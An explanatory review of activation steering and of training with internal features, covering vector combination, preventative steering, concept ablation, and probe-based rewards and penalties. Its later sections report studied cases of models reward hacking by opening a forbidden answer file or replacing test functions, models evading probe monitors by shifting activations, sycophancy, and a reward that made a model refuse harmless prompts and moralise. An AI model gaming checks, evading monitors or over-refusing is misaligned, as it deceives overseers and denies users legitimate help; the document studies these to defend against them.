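| Trait | Unsteered | Less sycophancy | More warmth | Both, plain addition | Both, new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
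| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 or 43.0 |

Reducing sycophancy alone lowered warmth by 35 points, and adding the warmth vector restored only 3.5 of them. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute this to interference between the vectors, but their effects on warmth are nearly additive. Adding the separate effects to the baseline gives 61.5 − 35 + 4.5 = 31, and the measured score was 30. The sycophancy vector removes warmth even on its own, and the warmth vector is too weak to make up for it.

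Their remedy rewrites each activation in new coordinates:

h = r + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂

Here r is the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors, and each trait has its own coordinate, z₁ or z₂. The researchers then shifted the coordinates or set them to target values, which gave warmth scores of 42 and 43. Raising z₁ by 1 adds v₁ itself, so the projection onto v₂ still moves by 0.3, whereas the correction in the previous example adds 1.10v₁ − 0.33v₂. The formula also implies that the new coordinates can only change how much of each original vector the model receives, so the improvement must come from better strengths, not new directions.

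Even the better result leaves the assistant 18.5 points colder than before. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that part of this loss is intrinsic, because the model's warmth is tied to its sycophancy. The company might do better to rebuild its sycophancy vector using examples in which the frank answers are as warm as the flattering ones.

### Five vectors with one main effect

Vectors that hardly overlap can still interfere, because later layers determine what each one does. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of AI agents in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Yap trained a linear probe to predict each trait from SAE features, then used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a direction in the residual stream. The largest cosine similarity between any two vectors was 0.086.

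Yap ran the model through 50 tasks at each setting, in which the model could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. A run counted as autonomous if the model never asked for help and as deferential otherwise. Tool use was the number of tool calls other than requests for help, persistence was the number of turns, and risk was the share of calls that ran code or wrote a file. The table shows how many standard deviations each vector moved each measure at a steering strength of 2.

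| Measure | Autonomy vector | Tool-use vector | Persistence vector | Risk vector | Deference vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.52 |
| Tool use | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| Persistence | 0.37 | 0.08 | −0.52 | −0.49 | 0.19 |
| Risk | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Deference | −0.94 | −0.68 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.52 |

Every vector made the model more autonomous and less deferential, including the one for deference. The persistence vector reduced persistence. No vector had its largest effect on its own trait. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly move the model along a single axis, from asking the user to acting alone.

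Some of this pattern comes from how the traits are measured. Autonomy and deference are defined as opposites, so they count as one result. A model that calls no tools also counts as autonomous, and the persistence and risk vectors mostly stopped the model from calling tools and did not make it more active. The evidence for a single axis therefore rests mainly on the other three vectors, which also raised tool use and risk. The small cosines are weaker evidence than they look, because nine of the ten pairs compare vectors from different layers, where a cosine is hard to interpret. Only the tool-use and risk vectors share a layer, and their cosine was −0.065.

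The vectors did differ in the kind of action they produced. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the tool calls ran code, up from none. With the tool-use vector at a higher strength, 88% of the calls were web searches. Similarly, the company could find that vectors for frankness, brevity and confidence all make its assistant blunter, each in a slightly different way.

This can happen because two perpendicular vectors can both point partly along w, the direction an activation has to move to make the model act alone. With w = (0.71, 0.71), the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect. Five mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of up to 1/√5, about 0.45, with the same w.

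The company should therefore measure how each vector changes each behaviour, as in Yap's table, and calculate the strengths from those effects instead of from cosines. There may be no usable solution. Suppose a developer wants to raise tool use by half a standard deviation without changing autonomy, using only the autonomy and tool-use vectors. If effects scaled with strength and added together, the developer would need strengths of about 7 for the autonomy vector and −9.7 for the tool-use vector, based on the table. But at a strength of 5, the autonomy vector alone stopped the model from calling any tools.

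### Adding separately extracted vectors

Early attempts to combine vectors had little success. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, made vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat: short-sightedness, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, opposition to immigration, and political sycophancy. They merged the five into one vector by summing or averaging, with or without individual weights, and then added or subtracted the result, which gave eight variants. Only short-sightedness changed substantially in the intended direction. Opposition to immigration tended to move in the wrong direction, falling when they added the merged vector and rising when they subtracted it.

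They had more success when they kept the vectors separate and added a different one at each layer from 11 to 15. Short-sightedness and wealth-seeking then changed about as much as they had under individual steering. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable. Sycophancy did not change, but its vector had hardly worked alone either.

*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, September 2026) reports better results from tuning the layer and strength of each vector before combining them. The researchers steered four models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, using difference-of-means vectors for the language of the answer, compliance with harmful requests, and brevity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the language vector worked best at layer 6 and the other two at layer 14. They kept these settings when they combined the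 vectors and did no further training.

Steering language and compliance together worked well, and on average it beat written instructions in all four models. Combining all three vectors did too, though results varied more between languages. However, prompting was an unusually weak baseline here, because the instructions had to ask safety-trained models not to refuse, and the models often refused anyway. For language and brevity, where refusal was not an issue, steering generally did worse than a prompt that asked for a short answer in the target language.

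Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly at right angles to each other. Three pairs of traits are not much evidence for this, and the slight overlap between language and brevity appeared in late layers, after the ones they steered. Yap's results also show that right angles are not enough. The vectors may also combine well because language, compliance and length, unlike sycophancy and warmth, are fairly independent in ordinary text, so the model has learned to vary each without the others.

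### ORBIT's joint rotation

If plain addition fails, a developer can use a more elaborate operation. ORBIT, by Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, rotates the activation towards several traits at once. It first gives each trait a plane that contains its difference-of-means vector and the main direction in which the contrasted examples vary beyond that difference. It then combines the planes into one subspace and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. For each trait k, it computes the projection sₖ onto the trait's unit vector bₖ, and a gate

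gₖ = max(0, −sₖ)

The gate is zero if the token already leans towards the trait. ORBIT adds up the vectors gₖbₖ to get a target direction, and rotates the part of the activation inside the subspace to point that way without changing its length. Suppose the vectors for warmth and frankness are at right angles and a token's projections onto them are −3 and −4, with nothing else in the subspace. The gates are 3 and 4, so the target points along (3, 4), and the rotation gives projections of 3 and 4, keeping the length at 5. A token that already had projections of 3 and 4 would not change.

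Rotation has little effect if the activation has only a small component in the subspace, so ORBIT can also add a push. The researchers tune the strength of this push for each combination of traits. They tested combinations of five tones (expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise) and of five personality traits (deception, evil, humour, empathy and sycophancy). Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 10 for each target trait. The table gives average grades for Llama-3.1-8B.

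| Traits at once | Unsteered | Difference of means | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 tone | 3.86 | 5.80 | 4.16 | 6.14 |
| 2 tones | 4.98 | 5.67 | 4.90 | 6.09 |
| 3 tones | 5.16 | 5.74 | 4.88 | 5.65 |
| 4 tones | – | 4.64 | 4.08 | 5.16 |
| 5 tones | – | 4.58 | 4.15 | 4.90 |
| 1 personality trait | 1.40 | 2.20 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| 2 personality traits | 1.69 | 2.27 | 1.82 | 3.36 |
| 3 personality traits | 1.86 | 2.21 | 1.85 | 3.83 |

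ORBIT had the highest grade in every row except the one for three tones. But the rows are hard to compare because the grader was apparently more lenient when it had several tones to consider. The unsteered model's grade rose from 3.86 with one tone to 5.16 with three, although each tone appeared equally often. ORBIT's gain over the unsteered model shrank from 2.28 to 0.49, partly because some tones conflict. The vectors for concise and expert had a cosine of −0.45 in a smaller Llama model, and no answer can be both entirely casual and entirely expert.

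An average can also hide one trait improving at the expense of another. With three tones as targets, the share that improved under ORBIT was 39% to 48% across models. With three personality traits, it was 58% to 72% under ORBIT and 28% to 58% under difference of means. These figures come from the paper's table, but its text gives lower ones for some settings. For two personality traits in the smallest model, for example, the text gives 57% where the table gives 81%.

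ORBIT can also raise one trait while lowering another. In one test, it made answers more casual and less expert. On six short tests of general ability, the steered model's accuracy mostly stayed within three percentage points of the unsteered model's.

### Classifiers and learned gates

K-Steering, from Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, has no separate vector for each trait. It trains one small neural network to recognise all the traits from an activation, and then moves the activation in the direction that most increases the network's scores for the wanted traits and reduces its scores for the unwanted ones:

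h′ = h − α∇L(h), where L(h) = (average score of unwanted traits) − (average score of wanted traits)

Because the network is not linear, the direction of the gradient depends on the activation. If a token's activation already represents warmth but not frankness, the gradient can point mostly towards frankness.

The researchers tested up to three tones or debating styles at once in models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. A second network, trained on the models' final layers, estimated how strongly each trait was present. K-Steering raised the probability of a single target trait by 0.17 to 0.56. With two targets, the average increase was 0.09 to 0.25, and with three it was 0.07 to 0.09. Some of the decline comes from the measure, because the network's probabilities add up to one, so three traits can't average more than a third.

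K-Steering usually beat the difference of means, though not for two tones in Mistral 7B. A language model that read the answers favored the same method as the network in only 10 of 15 comparisons, and these were the cases where the network had measured the largest differences. When the researchers steered every layer instead of one, neither method had a clear advantage.

Ghasemi and colleagues found K-Steering much less effective, often no better than no steering at all. They may have weakened it by using a network with layers half as wide as the original's and training it for 5 passes through the data instead of 30.

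MAT-STEER, from *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025), uses one vector per trait and learns a gate that sets each vector's strength at each token. Training also pushes the vectors towards right angles with each other. On toxic texts, the gate for the toxicity vector averaged 0.61, while the gates for unrelated traits averaged 0.14. On neutral texts, the gates stayed near zero. MSRS, from *Adaptive Multi-Subspace Representation Steering for Attribute Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), learns one subspace that the traits share and a separate one for each trait.

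In Ghasemi and colleagues' tests on personality traits, MAT-STEER barely changed the model. With three traits, it scored 1.78, compared with 1.71 for the unsteered model and 3.46 for ORBIT. Ghasemi and colleagues also compared ORBIT with MAT-STEER and MSRS at making answers more helpful, more coherent and shorter, which are common aims of preference training. ORBIT scored higher than both on helpfulness and coherence and gave shorter answers. The company should treat this ranking as provisional, because independent researchers would have more reason to tune every method equally well.

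The methods differ more in preparation than in the computation they add when the model runs. For three traits in Llama-3.1-8B, Ghasemi and colleagues' formulas imply about 12,000 operations per token for the difference of means, 540,000 for K-Steering at one layer and 2.4 million for ORBIT, which intervenes at 64 places. All are tiny compared with the billions of operations the model itself performs. But adding a trait to K-Steering requires retraining its network, and MAT-STEER and MSRS also need new training. ORBIT needs only contrasted examples of the new trait, up to 150 pairs in these tests, and a search for the strength of the extra push in each combination.

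### One vector, four tasks

All of these methods assume that a trait's direction keeps roughly the same meaning at different strengths and in combination with other directions. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives two counterexamples. Hewitt takes two claims from Anthropic's Chris Olah that make the hypothesis more precise: a model represents several concepts together by adding their directions, and a longer vector along a direction represents a stronger version of the concept or more confidence that it is present.

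In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. Each strength steers towards its own task alone, so increasing the strength does not produce more of the same trait. In the second experiment, he trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task.

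A toy example with two neurons shows how strength can change the task. Suppose one neuron starts to fire when the steering strength passes 1 and the other when it passes 3, and let the effects on two tasks be

effect on task A = max(α − 1, 0) − 2 · max(α − 3, 0)
effect on task B = max(α − 3, 0)

At a strength of 3, the effect on A is 2 and the effect on B is 0. At a strength of 5, the effect on A is 0 and the effect on B is 2. Real models have hundreds of thousands of neurons with such thresholds, and an optimiser can search thousands of dimensions for a vector that exploits them.

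The experiments refute the claim that every direction has one meaning. They don't show how often the vectors that developers extract from contrasted examples have more than one, because Hewitt trained his vectors to do so. To the objection that such vectors are unnatural, he replies that an average over activations is odd too. He invites anyone who disagrees to define "natural" in a way that excludes his counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist. Trained vectors also tend to steer better, so developers have a practical reason to use them. Shukla found that steering vectors rarely contain the SAE feature for their own concept, which supports Hewitt because it held for all four methods tested.

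Some extracted vectors show milder versions of the same behaviour. Yap's tool-use vector came from a probe, and nobody trained it to change its effect with strength. At a strength of 2, the share of tasks in which the model called no tools rose from 38% to 58%. At 3, it fell to 26%, and the model searched the web compulsively. The merged immigration vector that had the opposite of its intended effect is another example. The same vector can also work on one prompt and fail on the next. To explain this, Gao (2026) proposes in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that a concept has a central axis, and that the rest of the activation determines whether a push along this axis takes effect.

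On the other hand, the effects of the sycophancy and warmth vectors on warmth added up to within a point, and language and compliance vectors combined well in four models. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, but objects to relying on this without testing it. A simple test for the company is to steer with each vector alone, then with both, and compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. It should run this test at the strengths it plans to use, because effects that add up at low strengths may not at higher ones.

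### From a few traits to thousands of features

The experiments above control at most five traits at once. An SAE has tens of thousands of features or more, and nobody in these studies set even a hundred of them by hand.

A developer cannot control every feature independently. An activation in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 numbers, but the SAE that FSRL used for this model has about 65,000 features. Fixing the projections onto 2,304 independent directions determines the activation, and therefore its projections onto all the other features. The equations used to correct two overlapping vectors generally have no solution when there are more directions than dimensions.

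Problems start well before that limit, because even random directions overlap slightly. If a developer adds 1,000 of them at strength 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, the activation's projection onto each direction changes by 1, plus or minus about 0.5 because of overlap with the others. The sum of the added vectors has a length of about 32, roughly twice that of an activation at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. To keep the sum to half the activation's length, the developer would have to reduce every strength to about 0.24.

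A model avoids most of this interference by using few features at a time, and steering could do the same. FSRL takes this approach, adjusting dozens of features per token, but a learned policy rather than a person chooses the adjustments, so it doesn't give a developer a separate control for each feature.

Testing is another obstacle. Twenty traits with five settings each allow about 95 trillion combinations. Even testing only the 190 possible pairs, with four combinations of strengths per pair and 200 prompts per combination, would take 152,000 answers. Oozeer and colleagues limited their tests to three traits because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

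### Many aims in one reward

Preference training avoids the problem of setting each feature, because it scores whole answers. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of the aims,

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

and the optimal model from the first section multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). Suppose the assistant can respond to a weak business plan in three ways. A flattering answer scores 1 for warmth and 0 for frankness, a cold one scores 0 and 1, and an answer that is both kind and honest scores 0.9 for each. Let their original probabilities be 70%, 25% and 5%. With equal weights of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal model gives the kind and honest answer more than 99% of the time.

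In this example, training requires only a judgement of which whole answer is better, not separate directions for warmth and frankness. It can change the weights in whatever way makes the better answer more likely. Steering against a sycophancy vector that also encodes warmth would tend to replace the flattering answer with the cold one.

The example assumes that the model already gives the good answer some of the time and that the reward measures both aims correctly. In practice, the relative weights of the aims are usually implicit in the judges' choices. Aims can also conflict. If the judges value warmth three times as much as frankness and no available answer has both, the model will learn to flatter.

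Training also fixes one balance of traits for all users. Ghasemi and colleagues point out that a trained model cannot easily change its behaviour from one use to another, whereas steering strength can differ between a therapy service and a code reviewer. Little work has measured how training and steering compare on the same set of traits. K-Steering and ORBIT were compared mainly with other steering methods, and Kang and colleagues compared steering with prompts.

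If the company trains on comparisons, it should include some pairs in which judges prefer a kind and honest answer to a flattering one, and others in which they prefer it to a cold one. With only the first type, the model could learn that less warmth is better.

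## Using internal features during training

So far the company has treated steering and preference training as separate tools, even when it used both. It can also use its sycophancy vector during training to influence what the model learns from the comparisons, then release a model that needs no steering code. Researchers have tried adding the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training, removing the trait from the activations, and using a measurement of the trait as a reward or penalty.

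### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and takes it away afterwards. Adding flattery to a model that ought to flatter less sounds backwards, but a small calculation shows why it can work. Suppose the model's activations have an average reading of 1 along the sycophancy vector, and that flattering training data is easiest to predict when the reading is 5. Let w be the change in the reading that the weights learn and α the steering strength. If the error is squared, training minimises

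(1 + w + α − 5)²

Without steering, w ends up at 4, and the model stays flattering. With α = 4, the error is zero from the start, so there is no gradient on w and it doesn't change. When the developer removes the vector, the reading returns to 1. With α = 6, training moves w to −2 to offset the excess, so the reading is −1 once the vector is removed. Real fine-tuning changes far more than one reading, but there too, if something else already supplies the trait, the error doesn't push the weights to produce it.

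Anthropic tested the idea on the two open models for which it had built persona vectors. The researchers wrote fine-tuning datasets that induce evil, sycophancy or hallucination. One dataset paired mathematics questions with wrong answers, and models trained on it showed all three traits. Steering against the traits after training reversed the changes but lowered MMLU scores. Steering towards them during training limited the changes, with little or no loss on MMLU.

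The post *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* measures the difference in a more ordinary task. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased as 20 question-and-answer conversations. A model that has seen neither can't tell a new fact from an invented one, so learning the facts could also make it more likely to invent things. Fine-tuning did increase hallucination, and both kinds of steering brought it back to its original level. Fine-tuning also raised the share of new facts that the model answered correctly from about 6% to 93%. Steering after training cut that share to 37%, while preventative steering, which is applied during training, left it at 79%. Steering after training also lowered the model's MMLU score considerably, while preventative steering did not lower it.

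The same researchers applied preventative steering to harmless medical data that does not induce any of the traits. MMLU scores hardly changed, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero. The calculation predicts this drop when α is larger than the data requires. The company might welcome the lower sycophancy, but steering against it made Llama 2 markedly colder in an earlier test, and over-correction could do the same here.

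Preventative steering is applied only during training, so it adds no computation when the finished model runs. The company can keep its sycophancy vector as a monitor, but should first check it against fresh examples, because training has changed the activations that the vector is used to measure, possibly along the vector's own direction.

### Removing a direction during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, takes the opposite approach. The developer picks directions for concepts that the model should not use, removes them from the activations throughout fine-tuning, and lifts the restriction afterwards. If A is a matrix whose columns are unit vectors for those directions, at right angles to each other, each activation h becomes

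h′ = Ph, with P = I − AAᵀ

Ablation stops later layers from using the concept along direction A, so training can't reduce the loss by relying on it there. Unlike preventative steering, ablation doesn't require choosing a suitable strength, but it removes the concept even where it is legitimately useful for the task.

A model may also find another way to represent the concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a paper from Goodfire, worked this out for a small linear network. An encoder W turns an input into an activation, the projection P acts on it, and a final layer w reads the result. Every gradient that reaches W or w has first passed through P, so it has no component along A. The old representation of the concept stays exactly as it was, and a new one grows in the remaining directions at a rate of about

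‖Pw‖ · β

where β is how much the concept would help the best linear predictor. If the training data gives no reason to use the concept, β is zero and nothing grows. If it does, the regrowth starts with the first training step. In this toy network, lifting the restriction would bring back the concept's original influence and add whatever the new representation contributes.

Something similar happened in an image classifier that Fel and colleagues trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Every waterbird in the training photographs had a water background, and they erased information about the background partway through the network. A probe along the original background direction then did no better than chance, but a nonlinear probe at the same layer could still tell land from water. When they penalised the classifier for using the direction, they found it better to recompute the direction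 every hundred steps or so, so that the penalty kept up with changes in how the network represented the background.

### Probes as a source of reward

Besides adding or removing a vector, which changes the activations but not the training objective, a developer can change the objective itself. In 2024 Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe to detect sycophancy in a reward model's activations and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. The approach suits any quality that a probe can detect more easily than a person can judge it.

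Hallucination is a good example, because checking one claim about a historical figure takes a web search or an expert. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* describes a method called Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), tested on Gemma-3-12B-IT. The researchers first had Gemini 2.5, with web search, label true and false claims in Gemma's answers, along with good and bad corrections. They trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce those labels. The training then worked as follows:

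1. One probe finds the parts of an answer that make a factual claim.
2. A second probe estimates whether each claim is false.
3. Where it flags a claim, the model writes several candidate corrections or retractions into the answer.
4. Two more probes score the candidates, one for corrections and one for retractions, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kind more likely.

About 360 training steps cost roughly $2,500. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge.

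On 999 new prompts, the complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. On its own, the trained model made about 10% fewer false claims. Another 12.5 points came from using the probes to correct false claims, and 35 points came from the effect of those corrections on the rest of the answer, since a model that has corrected an early mistake is less likely to build on it. The same procedure gave the untrained model much of this last benefit (24.9%). RLFR therefore changed the model's disposition only modestly, and a company that wanted the full reduction would have to run the probes in every conversation.

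The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so training could not improve the reward by changing what they read. They worked equally well on the trained model's activations, so a developer can keep using them without hosting a second model.

### Penalising an internal signal of cheating

Reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the intended task, is an obvious candidate for a penalty. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open models did this in 50% to 96% of their attempts on common agent benchmarks. The researchers built a difference-of-means direction from simple examples of honest and dishonest code. The direction also responded to a text about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. Probes based on such signals caught some hacks that a language model missed when reading the agents' written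 reasoning.

In November, Goodfire used the signal in training. Booth (2026), in *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior*, described the result in TIME as a promising way to discourage models from cheating. Goodfire trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file in the same folder contained the exact number, and the instructions told the model not to open it. A correct solution on the first attempt earned a reward of 1 whether or not the model had opened the file.

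The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of attempts at one task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For each attempt i, they took the highest reading M of the reward-hacking direction, compared it with the other attempts, and subtracted the result from the reward:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λ · (Mᵢ − average M) / (standard deviation of M)

With λ = 0.4, a correct attempt one standard deviation above the average reading earns 0.6 instead of 1, and one that is equally far below earns 1.4. The honest attempt is now the better one. (The researchers also reduced λ when the rewards within a group barely differed.)

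With ordinary GRPO, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Penalizing a random direction instead of the probe's did not change this. With the probe penalty, peeking almost disappeared within ten updates, and the model went on to solve 96% to 98% of the puzzles without the file. It may not have worked through those puzzles diligently, because the target was always the lowest number in the range, a pattern the model could learn. Discarding the attempts in which the model peeked worked in only one of three runs.

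The effect carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden file of best moves, although the models had not been trained on these puzzles. The original model looked at the file in 30% of them. After ordinary training on Countdown it looked in 99%, and after training with the penalty in at most 0.4%. This is better evidence of a changed disposition than the Countdown scores, though the temptation is the same in both tasks.

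### Sycophancy with no flattering examples to remove

The same paper contains the experiment closest to the company's own problem. Blank and colleagues had earlier found that preference training made Olmo 3 much more sycophantic. The test measures how often the model gives in when told that its answer to a multiple-choice question is wrong. There were few flattering answers to remove from the preference data. When Fel and colleagues had a language model label the pairs, it found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of them, more often in the rejected answers than the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs picked out with their sycophancy vector reduced the behaviour only slightly.

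Fel and colleagues suggest that Olmo learned sycophancy from the overall pattern of the comparisons. A large Qwen model wrote most of the preferred answers and a tiny one wrote the rejected ones, and the large model is more than ten times as sycophantic in this test. DPO makes the model being trained more like the large model and less like the tiny one, including in ways that no single pair reveals. In contrast, Olmo's greater willingness to answer harmful requests traced back partly to particular pairs. Anthropic had also had some success using its vectors to filter training data. In a large set of real conversations, training on samples that strongly activated the sycophancy vector produced more sycophantic models, even after a language model had removed openly sycophantic answers. A company should still look for bad pairs, but its data may be unsafe even if it finds none.

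Fel and colleagues left the pairs alone and added a penalty to the DPO loss:

L = L_DPO + λ · E[ ( (∇s(h) · v) (h · v) )² ]

Here s is the preference margin (the difference between the two answers' scores inside the DPO loss), v is the sycophancy direction, and h is an activation. The first factor measures how much the margin would change if the activation moved along v, and the second measures how far along v the activation is. If the margin rises by 0.5 per unit of movement along v and the activation's projection is 2, the product is 1. The penalty is zero if sycophancy has no influence on which answer the model prefers, even if the model still represents sycophancy.

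In OLMo 3 7B, the method kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO, while the model still made nearly all of DPO's usual gains on six benchmarks. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering with the same vector did moderately well. Filtering, penalising individual answers, and prompting for the bad behaviour during training did no better than lowering the learning rate, which reduces sycophancy by teaching the model less of everything.

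These results make a penalty during DPO a serious option for the company. The training produces an ordinary set of weights, and λ offers some control over the balance. But the test counts every change of answer, so a model that never admitted a mistake would get a perfect score, and the company would still need its tests with users who are right. It would also have to choose the form of the penalty carefully, since several alternatives that worked on bird photographs failed on sycophancy.

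### Harmful answers and a comparison with DPO

Fel and colleagues compared an internal reward directly with DPO on harmful requests. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct to avoid harmful answers in three ways: DPO on pairs chosen by an automatic judge of harmfulness; an earlier method by Libon and colleagues, which changes the weights so that a probe on the model's own activations detects less harm; and RLFR with a difference-of-means direction on a frozen copy of the model. The second column shows results when the answer began with a few words of compliance, a weakness that Qi and colleagues had found in ordinary safety training. The final column shows how well the original harmfulness probe still separated harmful from safe answers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

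| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Harmfulness | Harmfulness after a compliant opening | New harmless prompts answered | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.70 | 0.81 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO | 0.25 | 0.55 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Training through the probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 67% | 0.84 |

The frozen-copy reward nearly eliminated harmful answers, including those that began compliantly. It also made the model refuse a third of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, while DPO did not increase refusals on that set. In each case, the researchers chose the least harmful model version that met a minimum for usefulness, which favours a version that refuses as much as that minimum allows. A developer who cared more about over-refusal might prefer DPO. The researchers also did only one training run per setting.

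With longer training, the frozen-copy reward led the model to produce long moralising passages and repeated refusals. The direction correctly gave these a low harm score, so they were rewarded even though they were useless as answers.

### Training against a detector

A larger problem, suggested by the last column of the table, is that training the model to score well on the company's probe may stop the probe from working. The company could then no longer rely on a low reading to tell whether a disposition had changed. Booth reports that some researchers consider training on internal signals taboo because of this risk.

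How the detector enters training makes a difference. Let q(y) be the detector's score for answer y. The developer wants to lower its average over the answers that the model π writes. The gradient of that average has two parts:

∇E[ q(y) ] = E[ q(y) ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇q(y) ]

The first part makes answers with high scores less likely. The second appears only if the detector uses activations from the model being trained, and it lowers an answer's score without changing its text. A developer can drop the second part by treating each score as a fixed number. Scoring the answers with a frozen copy of the model goes further, because the detector's score for a given text then never changes.

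Fel and colleagues tested the original detectors after training and then fitted new linear probes to the trained models. The scores for reward hacking are balanced accuracy, and the scores for the other two behaviours use the same measure as the Mistral table.

| Behaviour | How the detector entered training | Original detector | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | As a penalty on the reward | 0.98 → 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
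| Reward hacking | Gradient also passed through it | 0.98 → 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | As a reward | 0.87 → 0.84–0.86 | – |
| Harmfulness | Gradient passed through it | 0.87 → 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Sycophancy | As a penalty on the DPO margin | 0.98 → 0.93 | 1.00 |

Passing the gradient through the detector ruined the detector in both cases the researchers tried. After 400 updates, Mistral's original probe scored harmful answers as less harmful than safe ones. A new probe could still recover the information, but fitting one takes labelled examples of the behaviour, and a developer who believes the behaviour has disappeared might not think to look for any.

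### A less favourable benchmark

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a probe penalty can fail even without the second part of the gradient. In their paper, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Qwen3-4B learned to solve programming problems in an environment with a flaw that let it replace the function meant to test its code. The replacement is plainly visible in the code the model writes, so a probe isn't needed to detect it. The researchers penalised this hack using a probe trained on other data and ran the training ten times. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models were slightly worse at programming than before training. Using a language model as a judge didn't prevent reward hacking in most runs either.

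The model first exploited the probe's existing errors. Later, after hacking had become common, its activations also shifted so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. The penalty was only subtracted from the reward, and no gradient passed through the probe. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model would have kept each text's score constant, but the model could still have exploited the probe's existing errors.

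Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some of them at random. A monitor that was right only 70% of the time did as well as or better than the real probe and judge, which had been at least as accurate before training. A real monitor makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so a model can learn them, which it can't do with random mistakes. A probe's accuracy on a test set is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work as a training signal.

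These results qualify an earlier and more encouraging post, *Steering RL Training*, which used the same model and the same flaw. There, a probe penalty reduced reward hacking to zero in all three runs, compared with 79% without any intervention. But that probe was trained on examples of the hack on similar problems, the model's training was half as long, and three runs are few when outcomes vary this much. Wong and colleagues also had more success with a probe trained on the hack itself. It prevented hacking when they repeated the three runs that had supplied its examples, and it suppressed hacking in seven new runs. In the new runs, though, the model's activations shifted at least as far as they had with the first probe, so the probe was becoming less reliable as a check on the behaviour.

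One of their other environments rewards sycophancy. A model answers patients who suggest their own diagnosis, and it receives half marks for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. A third environment rewards invented biographical facts. In some cases, redesigning the monitors in these two environments brought the unwanted behaviour back to its level before training. Strong and frequent penalties suppressed hacking best but more often taught the model to evade the monitors. Including easier problems in the training also helped, because honest work then earned rewards more often.

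### What the developers reply

Goodfire argues that training changes behaviour far more easily than it changes representations, provided that the gradient can't flow through the probe. Its hallucination probes remained accurate, which supports this. In the programming environment, however, representations did change under an ordinary penalty, so the rule doesn't always hold. The probe, the task or the length of the training could explain the difference, but no experiment has yet varied these one at a time.

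In Booth's report, Fel replies that a pattern that has moved is not necessarily lost, because recalibrating the probe or using a more sophisticated one can detect it again. The tests of new probes support this. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, still considers loss of monitorability one of the problems to solve before the technique could be a major advance. Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who did not take part in the work, thinks it "could be a breakthrough" but says its usefulness depends partly on how much human effort it takes to identify the patterns. Booth also reports that the models in these tests were about 1/300 the size of the largest systems.

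*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) offers some further support, using a monitor that summarises how a model's activations change during an answer. Qu prepared the monitor on an early version of a coding model, without any examples of reward hacking from that model, and it still detected hacking in a later version. The monitor therefore kept working after ordinary training, which is a weaker test than training that uses the monitor. However, Qu also used the same representation to guide training, which reduced hacking and increased honest solutions.

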